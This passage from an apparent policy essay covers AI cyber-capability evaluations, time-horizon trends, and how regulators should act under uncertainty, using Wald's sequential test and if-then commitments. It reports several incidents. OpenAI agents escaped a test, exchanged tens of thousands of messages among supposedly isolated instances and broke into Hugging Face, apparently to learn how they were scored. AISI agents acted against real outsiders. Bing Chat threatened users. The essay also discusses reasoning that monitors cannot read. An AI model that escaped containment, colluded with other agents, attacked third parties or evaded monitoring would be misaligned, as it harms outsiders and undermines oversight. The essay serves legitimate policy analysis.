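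AISI also uses cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an attack takes many steps. One of them, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. A later version of Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10 attempts. That version was also the first model to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. A regulator who tested only new releases would have missed the difference between the two versions.

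The jump from no completions to six in ten could reflect a gradual improvement in skill. If a model has the same chance p of getting through each of 32 steps, it finishes with probability p³². At 90% a step, it finishes 3% of the time, at 96.3% it finishes 30% of the time, and at 98.4% it finishes 60% of the time. Real steps vary in difficulty, so these figures are only illustrations. Counting completed steps would have shown the improvement long before the first full completion.

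AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, "Zero Energy", simulates the network of a company that does sensitive research, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. It took five months to design and build, and one model solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

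A setup error exaggerates the result somewhat. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that both Astra models began with more access to the internal network than AISI had intended. The test may also understate what the models can do, since more computing power, better tools or a human guide could have improved their performance.

The same change of models looks much more gradual on a different test. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes an evaluation with 226 challenges in several grades of difficulty. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of them (15%) and GPT-6 Astra solved 86 (38%), but neither solved any in the top grade. On Zero Energy, the older model scored 0% and the newer one 100%. How sudden progress appears therefore depends partly on the test. A test with many levels of difficulty gives more warning than one with a single goal,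 and it stays useful for longer because some challenges remain unsolved.

Regulators have thus had graded signals of cyber capability for at least a year, and anyone who followed them would have expected large improvements. The speed of those improvements was much harder to predict, and AISI, which had some of the best data, underestimated it twice.

### The limit of METR's tests

METR had the same problem with its time horizons, which cover software tasks more generally. To estimate a horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model usually fails, and it was running out of them. In May 2026, it added an early version of Mythos Preview to its chart. On the same day, it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

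The estimates had become very uncertain before that. Understanding AI reports that METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours. If horizons double every four months, that range covers about 15 months of progress. Choices about the analysis also affected the estimates more as models approached the limit. When METR corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026, the estimated horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of older models changed less.

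The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizon estimated for any single model. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With a four-month doubling time, an error that large would shift the estimated date at which a model reaches a given horizon by almost five months. A regulator could tolerate this when planning years ahead, but not if a restriction takes effect at one particular horizon.

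A doubling in task length also doesn't always mean the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The factor of 2.8 for six-month-old evidence measures task length, so it could correspond to a large or a small difference in what a model can do.

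METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Models did worse at tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. So developers can't yet count on AI to solve the shortage of good tests.

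Earlier that month, METR had published a study of Anthropic based on almost three months of access to the company's internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, although the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. If a four-month doubling time fell to two months, the last row of the table above would apply, and an alarm set at a quarter of the dangerous level would come too late.

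The study was unusually up to date, with data on models Anthropic had not yet released. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgment. A regulator that wants recent evidence it can check would need the power to see such data itself.

### From capability to harm

These tests measure what a model can do, but the harm also depends on who has the model, whether they use it to attack, how well their targets defend themselves and how much damage a successful attack does. Zero Energy had no human defenders, and AISI tested the models without the safeguards that normally stop them from helping with attacks. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation,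 as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports.

He did think it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks on their own. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that he advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. By that advice, a risk analysis lasts about a year, and the doubling times above suggest that it may go out of date sooner.

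There is less evidence of harm, and it is more mixed. In September, Sanabria wrote in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* (2026) that criminals were using AI for fake messages and some parts of attacks, but that he had seen no increase in attacks on previously unknown software flaws. He suspected that known flaws still worked well enough for criminals. By December, according to The Jakarta Post, separate AI-assisted attacks had hit the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. These cases show that attackers use AI, but not how many of the attacks would have failed without it.

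Some critics think benchmarks are misleading even about capability. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that companies' records of real work show much weaker systems and slower progress than METR's chart suggests. OpenAI's data support the claim that systems are weaker. *Research acceleration* reports that in October 2026 OpenAI's agents completed 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Months earlier, METR's chart had put the best models at a similar success rate on far longer tasks.

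The data are less clear about the speed of progress. In March, OpenAI's agents completed 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks. By October, they completed 35% of tasks twice as long. At a success rate of around 30%, the tasks they could handle had therefore more than doubled in length in seven months. Naam's claim that progress is slow relies on a success rate of 80%. That rate may matter more to a business that wants to hand over work without checking it, but 30% may be enough for an attacker who can try hundreds of times.

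Capability tests can give earlier warning than records of harm, but they are a less certain guide to what will happen. For cyber attacks, regulators also have a rough idea of how much earlier the warning comes. Haigh cites AISI's finding that open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones by four to six months, down from its 2025 estimate of six to ten months. He expects models comparable to Astra to become openly available during 2027, though AISI cautions that open models may not repeat the latest jumps. Because an open release is irreversible, the lag is roughly the time in which a restriction on release could still work, and AISI needed about that long just to build Zero Energy.

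### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks. Between July 11 and 13, the agents escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. According to OpenAI's August report, OpenAI found on July 20 that its own agents had probably carried out the attack.

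METR investigated and published its own report in August. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be understanding how the test was scored. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by the consultancy Booz Allen, treats the case as proof that AI can carry out an entire attack on a real network by itself.

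OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking skill, but learned that its agents would attack an outside company without being told to and would cooperate on a large scale. Although earlier tests had found models breaking rules, none had prepared OpenAI for this combination. The agents also harmed a real company, so the episode resembles learning by doing more than laboratory testing.

AISI had its own incident while comparing two cyber ranges, using seven models and 122 runs in total. It had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it, and in a small number of runs they took sustained action against real people outside the test. AISI presented this as the kind of behaviour it exists to uncover in controlled evaluations, but this evaluation was not fully controlled, because it affected outsiders.

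The incident also interrupted the supply of evidence. AISI says in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it paused its highest-risk cyber tests until it had tightened internet access and set up live monitoring. It resumed most testing around the start of October. Evaluations of more capable models need more realistic conditions, which make accidents more likely, so testing may become slower just when models are changing fastest.

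### Warnings or late information

An incident is useful as a warning if it does limited harm, has the same cause as something worse and leaves time to act. The Hugging Face attack meets the first condition and probably the third. The time OpenAI staff spent on safety and alignment research rose by 77% between January and September, and it grew significantly faster after the incident. The company also paused some of its training.

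It is harder to say whether the attack has the same cause as a catastrophic loss of control. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a regulator gives an 8% probability to that hazard. If such an incident is five times as likely when the hazard is real, the probability rises to 30%. But perhaps agents that someone has told to hack will sometimes hack the wrong target, whether or not they would ever resist human control. If the incident is only 1.2 times as likely when the hazard is real, the probability rises only to 9.4%. With the break-even point of 10% from the earlier examples, a regulator who accepts the higher ratio should now restrict the system, and one who accepts the lower ratio should not. METR's finding about the motive gives some support to the lower ratio, since the agents seemed to be seeking information about their score and not lasting power. But they crossed a boundary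 that their developer believed was secure, and an agent with a worse motive could do the same.

The incident showed that agents would attack real companies unprompted. That evidence came too late to help regulators prevent that attack, but it could still be a warning about larger attacks by more capable agents.

### Hazards without a clear trend

Loss of control has no equivalent of AISI's cyber trend. The hazard depends on what models tend to do as well as what they can do, and training can make those tendencies safer or more dangerous from one version to the next. The tendencies are even harder to track when models recognise that they are being tested.

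Researchers can track some of the abilities involved over time. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures how long a task a model can complete without writing out its reasoning. This matters for control because supervisors can't read reasoning that a model doesn't write out. *Think Fast*, an earlier paper by the same team, predicted that this horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. GPT-6 Astra's is probably already between 15 and 40 minutes, though the estimate is rough because the model solves almost all of the team's tasks. So even where researchers could track an ability, it advanced years ahead of their forecast and reached the limit of their test.

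AISI has also found that AI is improving rapidly on tests of dangerous biology and chemistry. In 2025, it reported that non-experts using AI were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus as those with only internet access, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. The later laboratory trial found no significant benefit from AI. The two results are compatible, since writing a plan is easier than carrying it out, but they don't establish a trend. Both also concern existing viruses, so they provide little evidence about whether AI could help someone design a new weapon, and nobody can safely test that from start to finish.

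To set an alarm at a quarter of the dangerous level, a regulator needs some idea of where that level is. For cyber attacks, AISI can build a network that resembles a company's and see whether a model gets in. For novel weapons and loss of control, a regulator may see the underlying abilities improve every few months but not know whether the dangerous level is two doublings away or ten, or whether the latest model has already passed it.

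## Whether restriction should require evidence first

When tests can't show whether a model is dangerous, whether developers may release it depends on who has the burden of proof. They may release it if a regulator has to show that it is dangerous to stop them, but not if they first have to show that it is safe.

Max Tegmark and the policy analyst Dean Ball argued about whether AI companies should have to show that their systems are safe first in Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a debate about banning superintelligence. Tegmark wanted an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration. It would list the harms that society won't accept, such as teaching terrorists to make biological weapons, and each company would have to persuade independent experts that its system wouldn't cause them. Ball replied that regulators rarely ask anyone to prove a negative. An aircraft maker doesn't have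 to prove that its plane won't crash, only that the turbines and other parts meet technical standards. He doubted that such standards would work for a technology as general as AI. He also expected threatened industries to use the agency against useful technology, for example by demanding proof that a model wouldn't cost jobs.

Ball would let developers release what they like unless they are reckless or grossly negligent, and would make them pay for any harm. But he conceded that this approach fails in the worst cases, because no company could pay for a pandemic that did $100 trillion of damage, and nobody would be left to sue after human extinction.

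### Two errors and the standard of proof

A regulator can make two mistakes, restricting a safe system or allowing a dangerous one. In the running example, where use brings benefits of 10 a period and a real hazard does harm of 100, restricting a safe system loses 10 a period and allowing a dangerous one loses 90. In general, restriction is the better choice when the probability of a hazard is above

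cost of restricting a safe system / (cost of restricting a safe system + cost of allowing a dangerous one).

Here that is 10/100, the same 10% as before. The formula also shows how much worse a given standard of proof implies one mistake is than the other. Someone who would restrict a system only if it is more likely than not to be dangerous treats the two mistakes as equally bad. Someone who wants to be 95% sure of the danger treats a needless restriction as 19 times worse than a missed hazard, which is hard to defend if the hazard is a pandemic. A rule that lets developers release only systems with less than a 1% chance of a hazard implies that a missed hazard is 99 times worse than a needless restriction.

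The table applies three rules to a regulator who has a prior of 8% and uses the earlier test, which catches 70% of hazards and falsely flags 20% of harmless systems.

| Rule | Clean result (3% chance of a hazard) | Flag (23% chance of a hazard) |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict only if a hazard is more likely than not | Allow | Allow |
| Restrict above the break-even point of 10% | Allow | Restrict |
| Allow only if the chance of a hazard is below 1% | Restrict | Restrict |

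If either side bears a heavy burden of proof, the test is useless, because no result would meet the standard and the outcome would be whatever the default is. More testing might not help the developer either. If there is a 20% chance that all the tests share a blind spot, clean results can't bring the 8% below about 1.7%, so no developer could meet the 1% standard with tests of that kind. Ball's objection about proving a negative is a serious objection to such standards.

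Whether companies must show safety or others must prove danger also affects who looks for evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes legal advice to companies not to write down dangers in their own products, since an opposing lawyer could use the documents in court. A company that may sell its product until someone else proves it dangerous has little reason to search for problems. A company that must show its product is safe has a reason to run tests, but also a reason to choose tests that make the product look safe.

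### What one must believe to favour early rules

Ball made his case for waiting in Hyperdimensional's *The Timing of AI Regulation*, a 2024 blog post against SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from advanced AI models. The bill would not have applied to any model then available. Its supporters feared that waiting for a dangerous model would mean acting too late. Ball answered that this fear makes sense only to someone who believes all of the following:

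- Models will leap from doing little harm to being able to cause a catastrophe.
- The dangerous models will be uncontrolled. They might be open from the start, their developers might guard them poorly, open developers might quickly copy closed models, or a malicious group might build its own.
- Governments will remain indifferent while this happens, probably over 6 to 18 months.

He found the leap the most believable of these. A small gain in hacking skill could do a lot of damage if it exposed a valuable target with weak security. But he thought the whole combination was very unlikely.

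Several beliefs are less likely to all be true than any one of them alone. Using invented numbers, if a sudden leap had a 50% chance and the other two failures had independent chances of 30% and 20%, the chance of all three would be 3%. However, a sudden leap would also give developers and governments less time to react. If it raised the chance of each of the other two failures to 60%, the combined probability would be 18%. Even a 3% chance could justify a rule that would prevent the catastrophe, provided the losses from the catastrophe were more than about 33 times the losses from the rule.

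The list also sets stricter conditions than are needed to justify early rules. Governments may act too late because they are slow, even if they aren't indifferent, and a model could reach a dangerous level gradually, rather than in a leap, without testers noticing.

### Whether serious harm has to be shown first

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, saying regulation had to be based on empirical evidence and science. Ball wrote that year that existing models were not dangerous. That claim has been harder to defend since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, though the attack was not a catastrophe and people disagree about what it showed. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, but warns that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous. GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or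 it won’t* calls the dangers seen so far "crisis risks", which could kill people but not end civilisation, and says they justify regulation.

Casper and colleagues object that evidence can be missing because of what people choose to study and publish. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. Researchers can count a language model's openly prejudiced statements much more easily than they can detect subtle bias. Hazards that have never occurred leave no record. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine times before the launch that destroyed it, and those successes contributed to engineers neglecting warnings. Nine successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 28% (with 95% confidence).

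Bias in the evidence can also exaggerate danger. GZERO Media points out that AI companies preparing to sell shares benefit from making their models seem all-powerful. A regulator who knows only that companies choose what to disclose can't tell whether their disclosures overstate or understate the danger. This uncertainty is a better reason to require more disclosure than to assume the worst.

### Whether the evidence will come before the harm

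In 2024, Ball expected developers of closed models to monitor their users and cut off anyone who misused the models. He also expected companies that publish their models to test them first and withhold any that could cause a catastrophe. Rinehart goes further in *The Value of Waiting* (2025), writing that for existential risks "detection is more important than prevention".

Detection is useful only if someone can still act on it. That is possible with a closed model, which its developer can withdraw, but not with an open model or a virus that is already spreading. The Hugging Face attack also counts against Ball's confidence in closed developers, because OpenAI didn't identify its own agents as the probable attackers until four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. But the evidence did arrive before anything much worse happened, as advocates of waiting predict. Whether a smaller incident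 would also come before a catastrophe depends on the catastrophe's cause, and one case isn't enough to settle that.

Governments must then turn the evidence into rules. Ball pointed to how quickly the US government took control of daily life during the pandemic, and he thought it could use the Defense Production Act to seize a laboratory's computers at once. The record since then is mixed. California passed a less demanding law, SB 53, in 2025, and New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on advanced AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). But a year after SB 53 passed, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) discussed choices California still had to make in implementing it.

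Congress has been slower. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, writes that the Hugging Face attack and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, did more than anything else to build support there for action. Four in five Americans want to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. But President Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding his veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Wiblin wants much stronger regulation, but those thresholds don't depend on his views. Even if evidence persuades most of the public, Congress may not pass a law within Ball's 6 to 18 months.

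### Whether later rules will be better

Ball's most practical argument is that nobody can write good rules for a technology whose form is still unknown. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he gave the example of AI systems that learn new skills on the job. Developers might let a model consult a much longer record of its work, which would change little for regulators. Or the model might change its own parameters as it learned, so the system in use would no longer be the one anyone had tested. Rules written for one design could be wrong for the other.

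Ball's change of mind shows how waiting can work. He opposed SB 1047 but supported the later SB 53, partly because OpenAI's o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before answering, convinced him that AI would advance quickly. SB 53 was also far less controversial. Ball added that no catastrophe had occurred that SB 1047 would have prevented. This is true, but a year without a catastrophe would have been likely even if the risk had been real.

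The main difficulty with waiting is that governments may end up writing the rules after a disaster. Ball himself writes that a government that feels threatened "tends to lash out aggressively". Wiblin expects that after a serious incident many more legislators would become involved, most of them knowing little about AI, and that an angry public might welcome interference with AI companies for its own sake. Fist, Khan and colleagues also worry about poorly reasoned measures, such as broad bans on new data centres, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. If they are right, postponing a modest rule today could lead to a much worse one later.

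Advocates of waiting can reply that people should draft good laws now and pass them when the evidence comes. Wiblin also recommends this preparation. But officials can't learn how a law works in practice from a draft. If they pass a modest law early, they can see its effects and correct it, provided they are willing to.

### Which step is harder to reverse

Rinehart bases his case on real options, the business version of the option value discussed earlier. In his view, a regulator that can pass a rule now or later benefits from keeping that choice open, as a company does with an investment. Meanwhile, the regulator can use existing tools, including consumer protection, product recalls and more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI.

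Those who want early restrictions use the same reasoning about the technology, which they want to hold back until they know more. Each side is protecting a choice that it thinks the other would close off. To compare them, let w be the chance that a regulator can withdraw an allowed system after bad news, and r the chance that it can lift a restriction after good news. With the earlier numbers, a prior of 8% and a perfect test between the two periods,

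value of allowing now = 4 + 7.2w

value of restricting now = 9.2r.

Someone who puts w at 30% and r at 90% should restrict the system now, by 8.3 to 6.2, while someone who puts w at 80% and r at 50% should allow it, by 9.8 to 4.6. They agree about the hazard, the benefits and the test, and disagree only about which decision they could undo. Once w is above about 72%, allowing is better even if restrictions are always easy to lift.

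Rinehart's analogy leaves out w. Holding authority in reserve does little good if the regulator can't use it effectively later, and a product recall doesn't remove copies of a published model from other people's computers. His argument is much stronger for a closed model that few businesses depend on.

There are also good reasons to doubt that r is high. Ball warned in the interview that "regulation invites path dependency". He worried that rules that harm open models might leave a few companies with enormous power, although he allowed that open models might turn out to be a bad idea. Leicht observes in *Locked Down* that recent US interventions in AI are often half-reversed but that "something usually sticks".

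However, a technology can become entrenched without any regulation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom requested in the month of his veto, argues that early choices about both technology and policy can create lasting path dependencies, as happened with the internet. An industry's investments and its customers' habits are harder to reverse than a restriction, which legislators can set to expire.

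### Tobacco and recombinant DNA

The tobacco industry shows how a demand for evidence can delay protection. In 1964, the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. Casper and colleagues quote a cancer doctor who told Congress the next year to take no action without "reasonably positive evidence", and smoking went on to kill millions of people. S. J. Green, head of research at British American Tobacco, helped run the company's campaign to play down the danger, but later called the demand for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay".

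Casper and colleagues compare the doctor's words with similar ones in a 2024 letter against SB 1047, but the resemblance proves little, since an honest person who found the evidence weak would say much the same. Tobacco is also an imperfect precedent for acting before there is evidence, because much of the evidence already existed by 1965. It better supports the narrower point that an industry with a lot to lose can keep demanding stronger proof.

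The early rules on recombinant DNA were too cautious. After the Asilomar conference of 1975, the US National Institutes of Health issued strict guidelines that prohibited some experiments and confined others to secure laboratories. Further research suggested that most of the work was much less dangerous than scientists had feared, and the agency relaxed the rules in stages from 1979. The rules had made some research slower and more expensive than necessary, but the agency could revise them without new legislation, and the scientists they restricted had good reason to ask for changes. An AI law that protected established companies from competitors would still have defenders even if the danger turned out to be small.

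One case on each side can't show which mistake is more common. People also tend to remember warnings that came true, so a list of ignored dangers will make precaution look better than a list of all feared dangers would.

### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues don't think weak evidence always justifies restriction. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with AI systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition facts on packaging is process regulation. They argue that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because process rules help improve that understanding.

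"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" proposes 15 goals for rules that help governments gather evidence about AI risks. Developers would register their most advanced systems, assess the risks, pay for independent assessments, monitor how people use the systems after release and report serious incidents. The law would protect whistleblowers, and courts could compare a company's safety records with those of its competitors. Governments could adopt these rules without first agreeing on which hazards are real. In February 2025, the US government fully met only one of the goals, which was to have an institute that studies AI risks.

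Bommasani and colleagues reach a similar position in the California report, although Casper and colleagues had criticised an earlier article by Bommasani and others for being vague and not disclosing five authors' ties to industry. The report's definition of evidence includes modelling, simulations, adversarial testing and historical comparison as well as observed harm. It recommends more disclosure, legal protection for outside testers and a system for reporting harmful events. It also advises policymakers to revise the thresholds that determine which companies are covered, or replace the measures behind them, as the technology changes.

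The running example shows why both camps might accept such rules. Suppose the rules improve the available test from catching 50% of hazards with 30% false alarms to catching 70% with 20%. If the first step is reversible, the improvement is worth 2.36 to a regulator, whether they restrict or allow first. A regulator who has already made an irreversible decision gains nothing from the better test.

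AEI reports that the California, New York and Illinois laws are built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The FRONTIER Act in Congress would go further. According to Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, the bill would require large developers to publish their safety frameworks and undergo annual audits. Companies with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in recent AI spending would also need licensed outside assessors to judge whether their frameworks were adequate.

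Casper and colleagues consider the downside of a rule such as compulsory registration negligible, since at worst some companies would do unnecessary paperwork. They worry less than their critics that such a rule would lead to stricter ones, because those would follow only if the new information persuaded policymakers. But the downside depends on the rule. Amuse on X imagines a city with three qualified bridge inspectors and a nine-month wait for each, where the shortage has the same effect as a ban. Compulsory assessments before release could have that effect on AI, and the largest companies would be best able to pay for them. The FRONTIER Act would require an annual review of whether there are enough assessors.

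The evidence may also be poor. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko (2026) reports that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. And someone has to act on the results. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology says that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour without other tools (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act would allow emergency restrictions where a catastrophic risk is imminent, but officials would still have to decide how much evidence of imminent danger is enough.

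## Rules that tie restrictions to evidence in advance

Before any evidence arrives, officials can decide which test results will lead to a restriction, which will lead to permission and which will call for another test. Statisticians call this a stopping rule. Without one, people can keep asking for more tests until they get a result they like, and then stop.

### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald worked out the best-known stopping rule in the 1940s, to help factories check their products with as few tests as possible. For an AI model, it uses the ratio

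R = P(results so far if the model is dangerous) / P(results so far if it is safe).

Let α be the chance the regulator will accept of restricting a safe model, and β the chance it will accept of clearing a dangerous one. The regulator keeps testing until R reaches one of two boundaries:

restrict if R ≥ (1 − β)/α

clear if R ≤ β/(1 − α).

To derive the first boundary, suppose the regulator restricts a model when R reaches A. Any series of results that ends in restriction is then at least A times as likely with a dangerous model as with a safe one. Dangerous models are restricted with probability 1 − β, so safe ones are restricted with probability at most (1 − β)/A. Setting this bound equal to α gives A = (1 − β)/α.

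Suppose the regulator accepts a 20% chance of restricting a safe model and a 1% chance of clearing a dangerous one. It then restricts the model once the evidence favours danger by about 5 to 1 (0.99/0.20), but clears it only once the evidence favours safety by 80 to 1 (0.80/0.01).

The earlier test catches 70% of hazards and falsely flags 20% of harmless systems, so each flag multiplies R by 3.5 and each clean result multiplies it by 0.375. Two flags in a row are enough to restrict the model, and five clean results in a row to clear it. On average, the rule takes about four tests to reach a decision on a dangerous model and eight on a harmless one. A regulator who fixed the number of tests in advance would need 11 to stay within the same error rates.

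This assumes that the tests err independently. If there is a 20% chance that they share a blind spot, as in the earlier example, clean results can never favour safety by more than 5 to 1. The regulator could then never clear a model under the rule without finding a different kind of test.

### What to allow while testing continues

Wald's rule determines when to stop testing, but not whether people may use the model in the meantime. For a regulator who starts with an 8% probability of a hazard, testing stops when evidence of 5 to 1 for a hazard raises that probability to 30%, or when evidence of 80 to 1 against one lowers it to 0.1%. Between those two probabilities, testing continues, even though the regulator's break-even point is 10%.

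Suppose that each test takes one period and that, as before, allowing a dangerous system loses 90 a period while restricting a safe one loses 10. Allowing the model throughout testing has an expected loss of 0.08 × 4 × 90, or about 29. Restricting it has an expected loss of 0.92 × 8 × 10, or about 74. Allowing the model is therefore the default with the lower expected loss if the regulator can withdraw it afterwards. If the developer would publish the model's parameters, allowing it during testing can't be undone. A regulator can also choose something in between, such as a cap on use that rises as evidence accumulates, as in Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limits.

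Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a default OpenAI adopted in August 2026 for responding to alerts from automated monitors, which look for signs that a model is stealing data or evading its safeguards. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a likely serious violation is false. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

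A rule for approving models also needs a deadline, since the results could stay between the two boundaries for years. The rule should specify what happens if the evidence is still inconclusive at the deadline.

### Leaving time to act

A regulator who waits for a model to become dangerous before ordering safeguards will get them late. If safeguards take L months to build and the measured ability doubles every D months, the trigger should be at

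2^(−L/D) × the dangerous level.

If safeguards take 12 months to put in place and an AI's ability doubles every four months, its ability will double three times in that period, so the trigger should be at one-eighth of the dangerous level. If the evidence is old, the trigger must be even lower, because the AI's ability will have grown since it was measured.

| Doubling time | Trigger if evidence is current | Trigger if evidence is six months old |
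|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1/2.8 of the dangerous level | 1/4.8 |
| 4 months | 1/8 | 1/23 |
| 2 months | 1/64 | 1/512 |

Underestimating or overestimating the doubling time can do harm. A regulator that sets the trigger at one-eighth will have the safeguards ready a year early if the true doubling time is eight months, and six months late if it is two months.

Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, included a sixfold buffer. A buffer of that size lasts just over ten months if the quantity it applies to doubles every four months. Anthropic dropped the figure in October 2024 because, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be. That is a fair criticism of the number six, but a margin is still needed.

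The calculation also assumes that danger grows in proportion to the measure, but an eightfold increase in the length of hacking task a model can complete may not mean eight times the damage, or any more damage if defenders improve as quickly. Ability can rise in jumps, as it did on AISI's hardest cyber range, so one release could be below the trigger and the next above the dangerous level. Once a restriction depends on a score, developers also have a reason to keep that score low without making the model safer. A low trigger is therefore a better basis for cheap, reversible steps, such as building safeguards and testing more often, than for a long ban.

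### If-then commitments

Developers began writing such triggers into their own policies in 2023. Karnofsky (2024) describes an if-then commitment as a developer's promise to have risk mitigations Y in place if a model has capability X, and to delay deployment if necessary. Transformer credits the idea to METR, the researcher Paul Christiano, Karnofsky and the UK government, among others.

These promises are attractive because people can accept them without agreeing on how likely the danger is. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) points out that they need to agree only on what would have to be done if certain situations arose. Someone who thinks there is a 1% chance that models will soon help novices make biological weapons can sign the same commitment as someone who thinks the chance is 30%, but will expect it to be less of a burden. By mid-2024, Anthropic,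 OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published fairly detailed frameworks of this kind, and 16 companies had said they would have one by early 2025.

A commitment can also make it reasonable to allow a technology now. In the earlier comparison, allowing the system was the better first step if the chance that the regulator could withdraw it after bad news was high enough. Developers' promise to stop raises that chance only if they are likely to keep it.

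### The first thresholds

Anthropic's original policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). A model that could help people with modest expertise make chemical or biological weapons would need ASL-3, which includes filters to block dangerous requests and better protection against theft of the model. Anthropic applied these safeguards to some models in May 2025 without establishing that the models had crossed the threshold.

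Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) calls this situation a "zone of ambiguity". Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But the results did not show that the risk was high, and slower studies used models that were out of date by the time the studies finished. In Wald's terms, the evidence had reached neither boundary, so Anthropic followed its default for unclear cases. The safeguards proved manageable, which made precaution easier than it would be if the required step were a long pause.

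OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, also has two thresholds, High and Critical. In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cybersecurity, again as a precaution. On August 7, it concluded that its unreleased Astra model might be Critical and applied its strictest controls before it was sure. It rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in September and then released it, but limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. The first Critical rating came only seven months after the first High one. A developer that started building the stronger safeguards at the first High rating, and needed a year to finish, would have been five months late.

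The thresholds led to stronger protection even when the evidence was unclear. Neither company's rating led it to withhold a model from the public indefinitely.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

The strictest part of Anthropic's original policy was a pledge to pause training temporarily if its models outpaced its safety measures. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company as saying that the ASL system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" in that case. Anthropic removed this commitment in February 2026.

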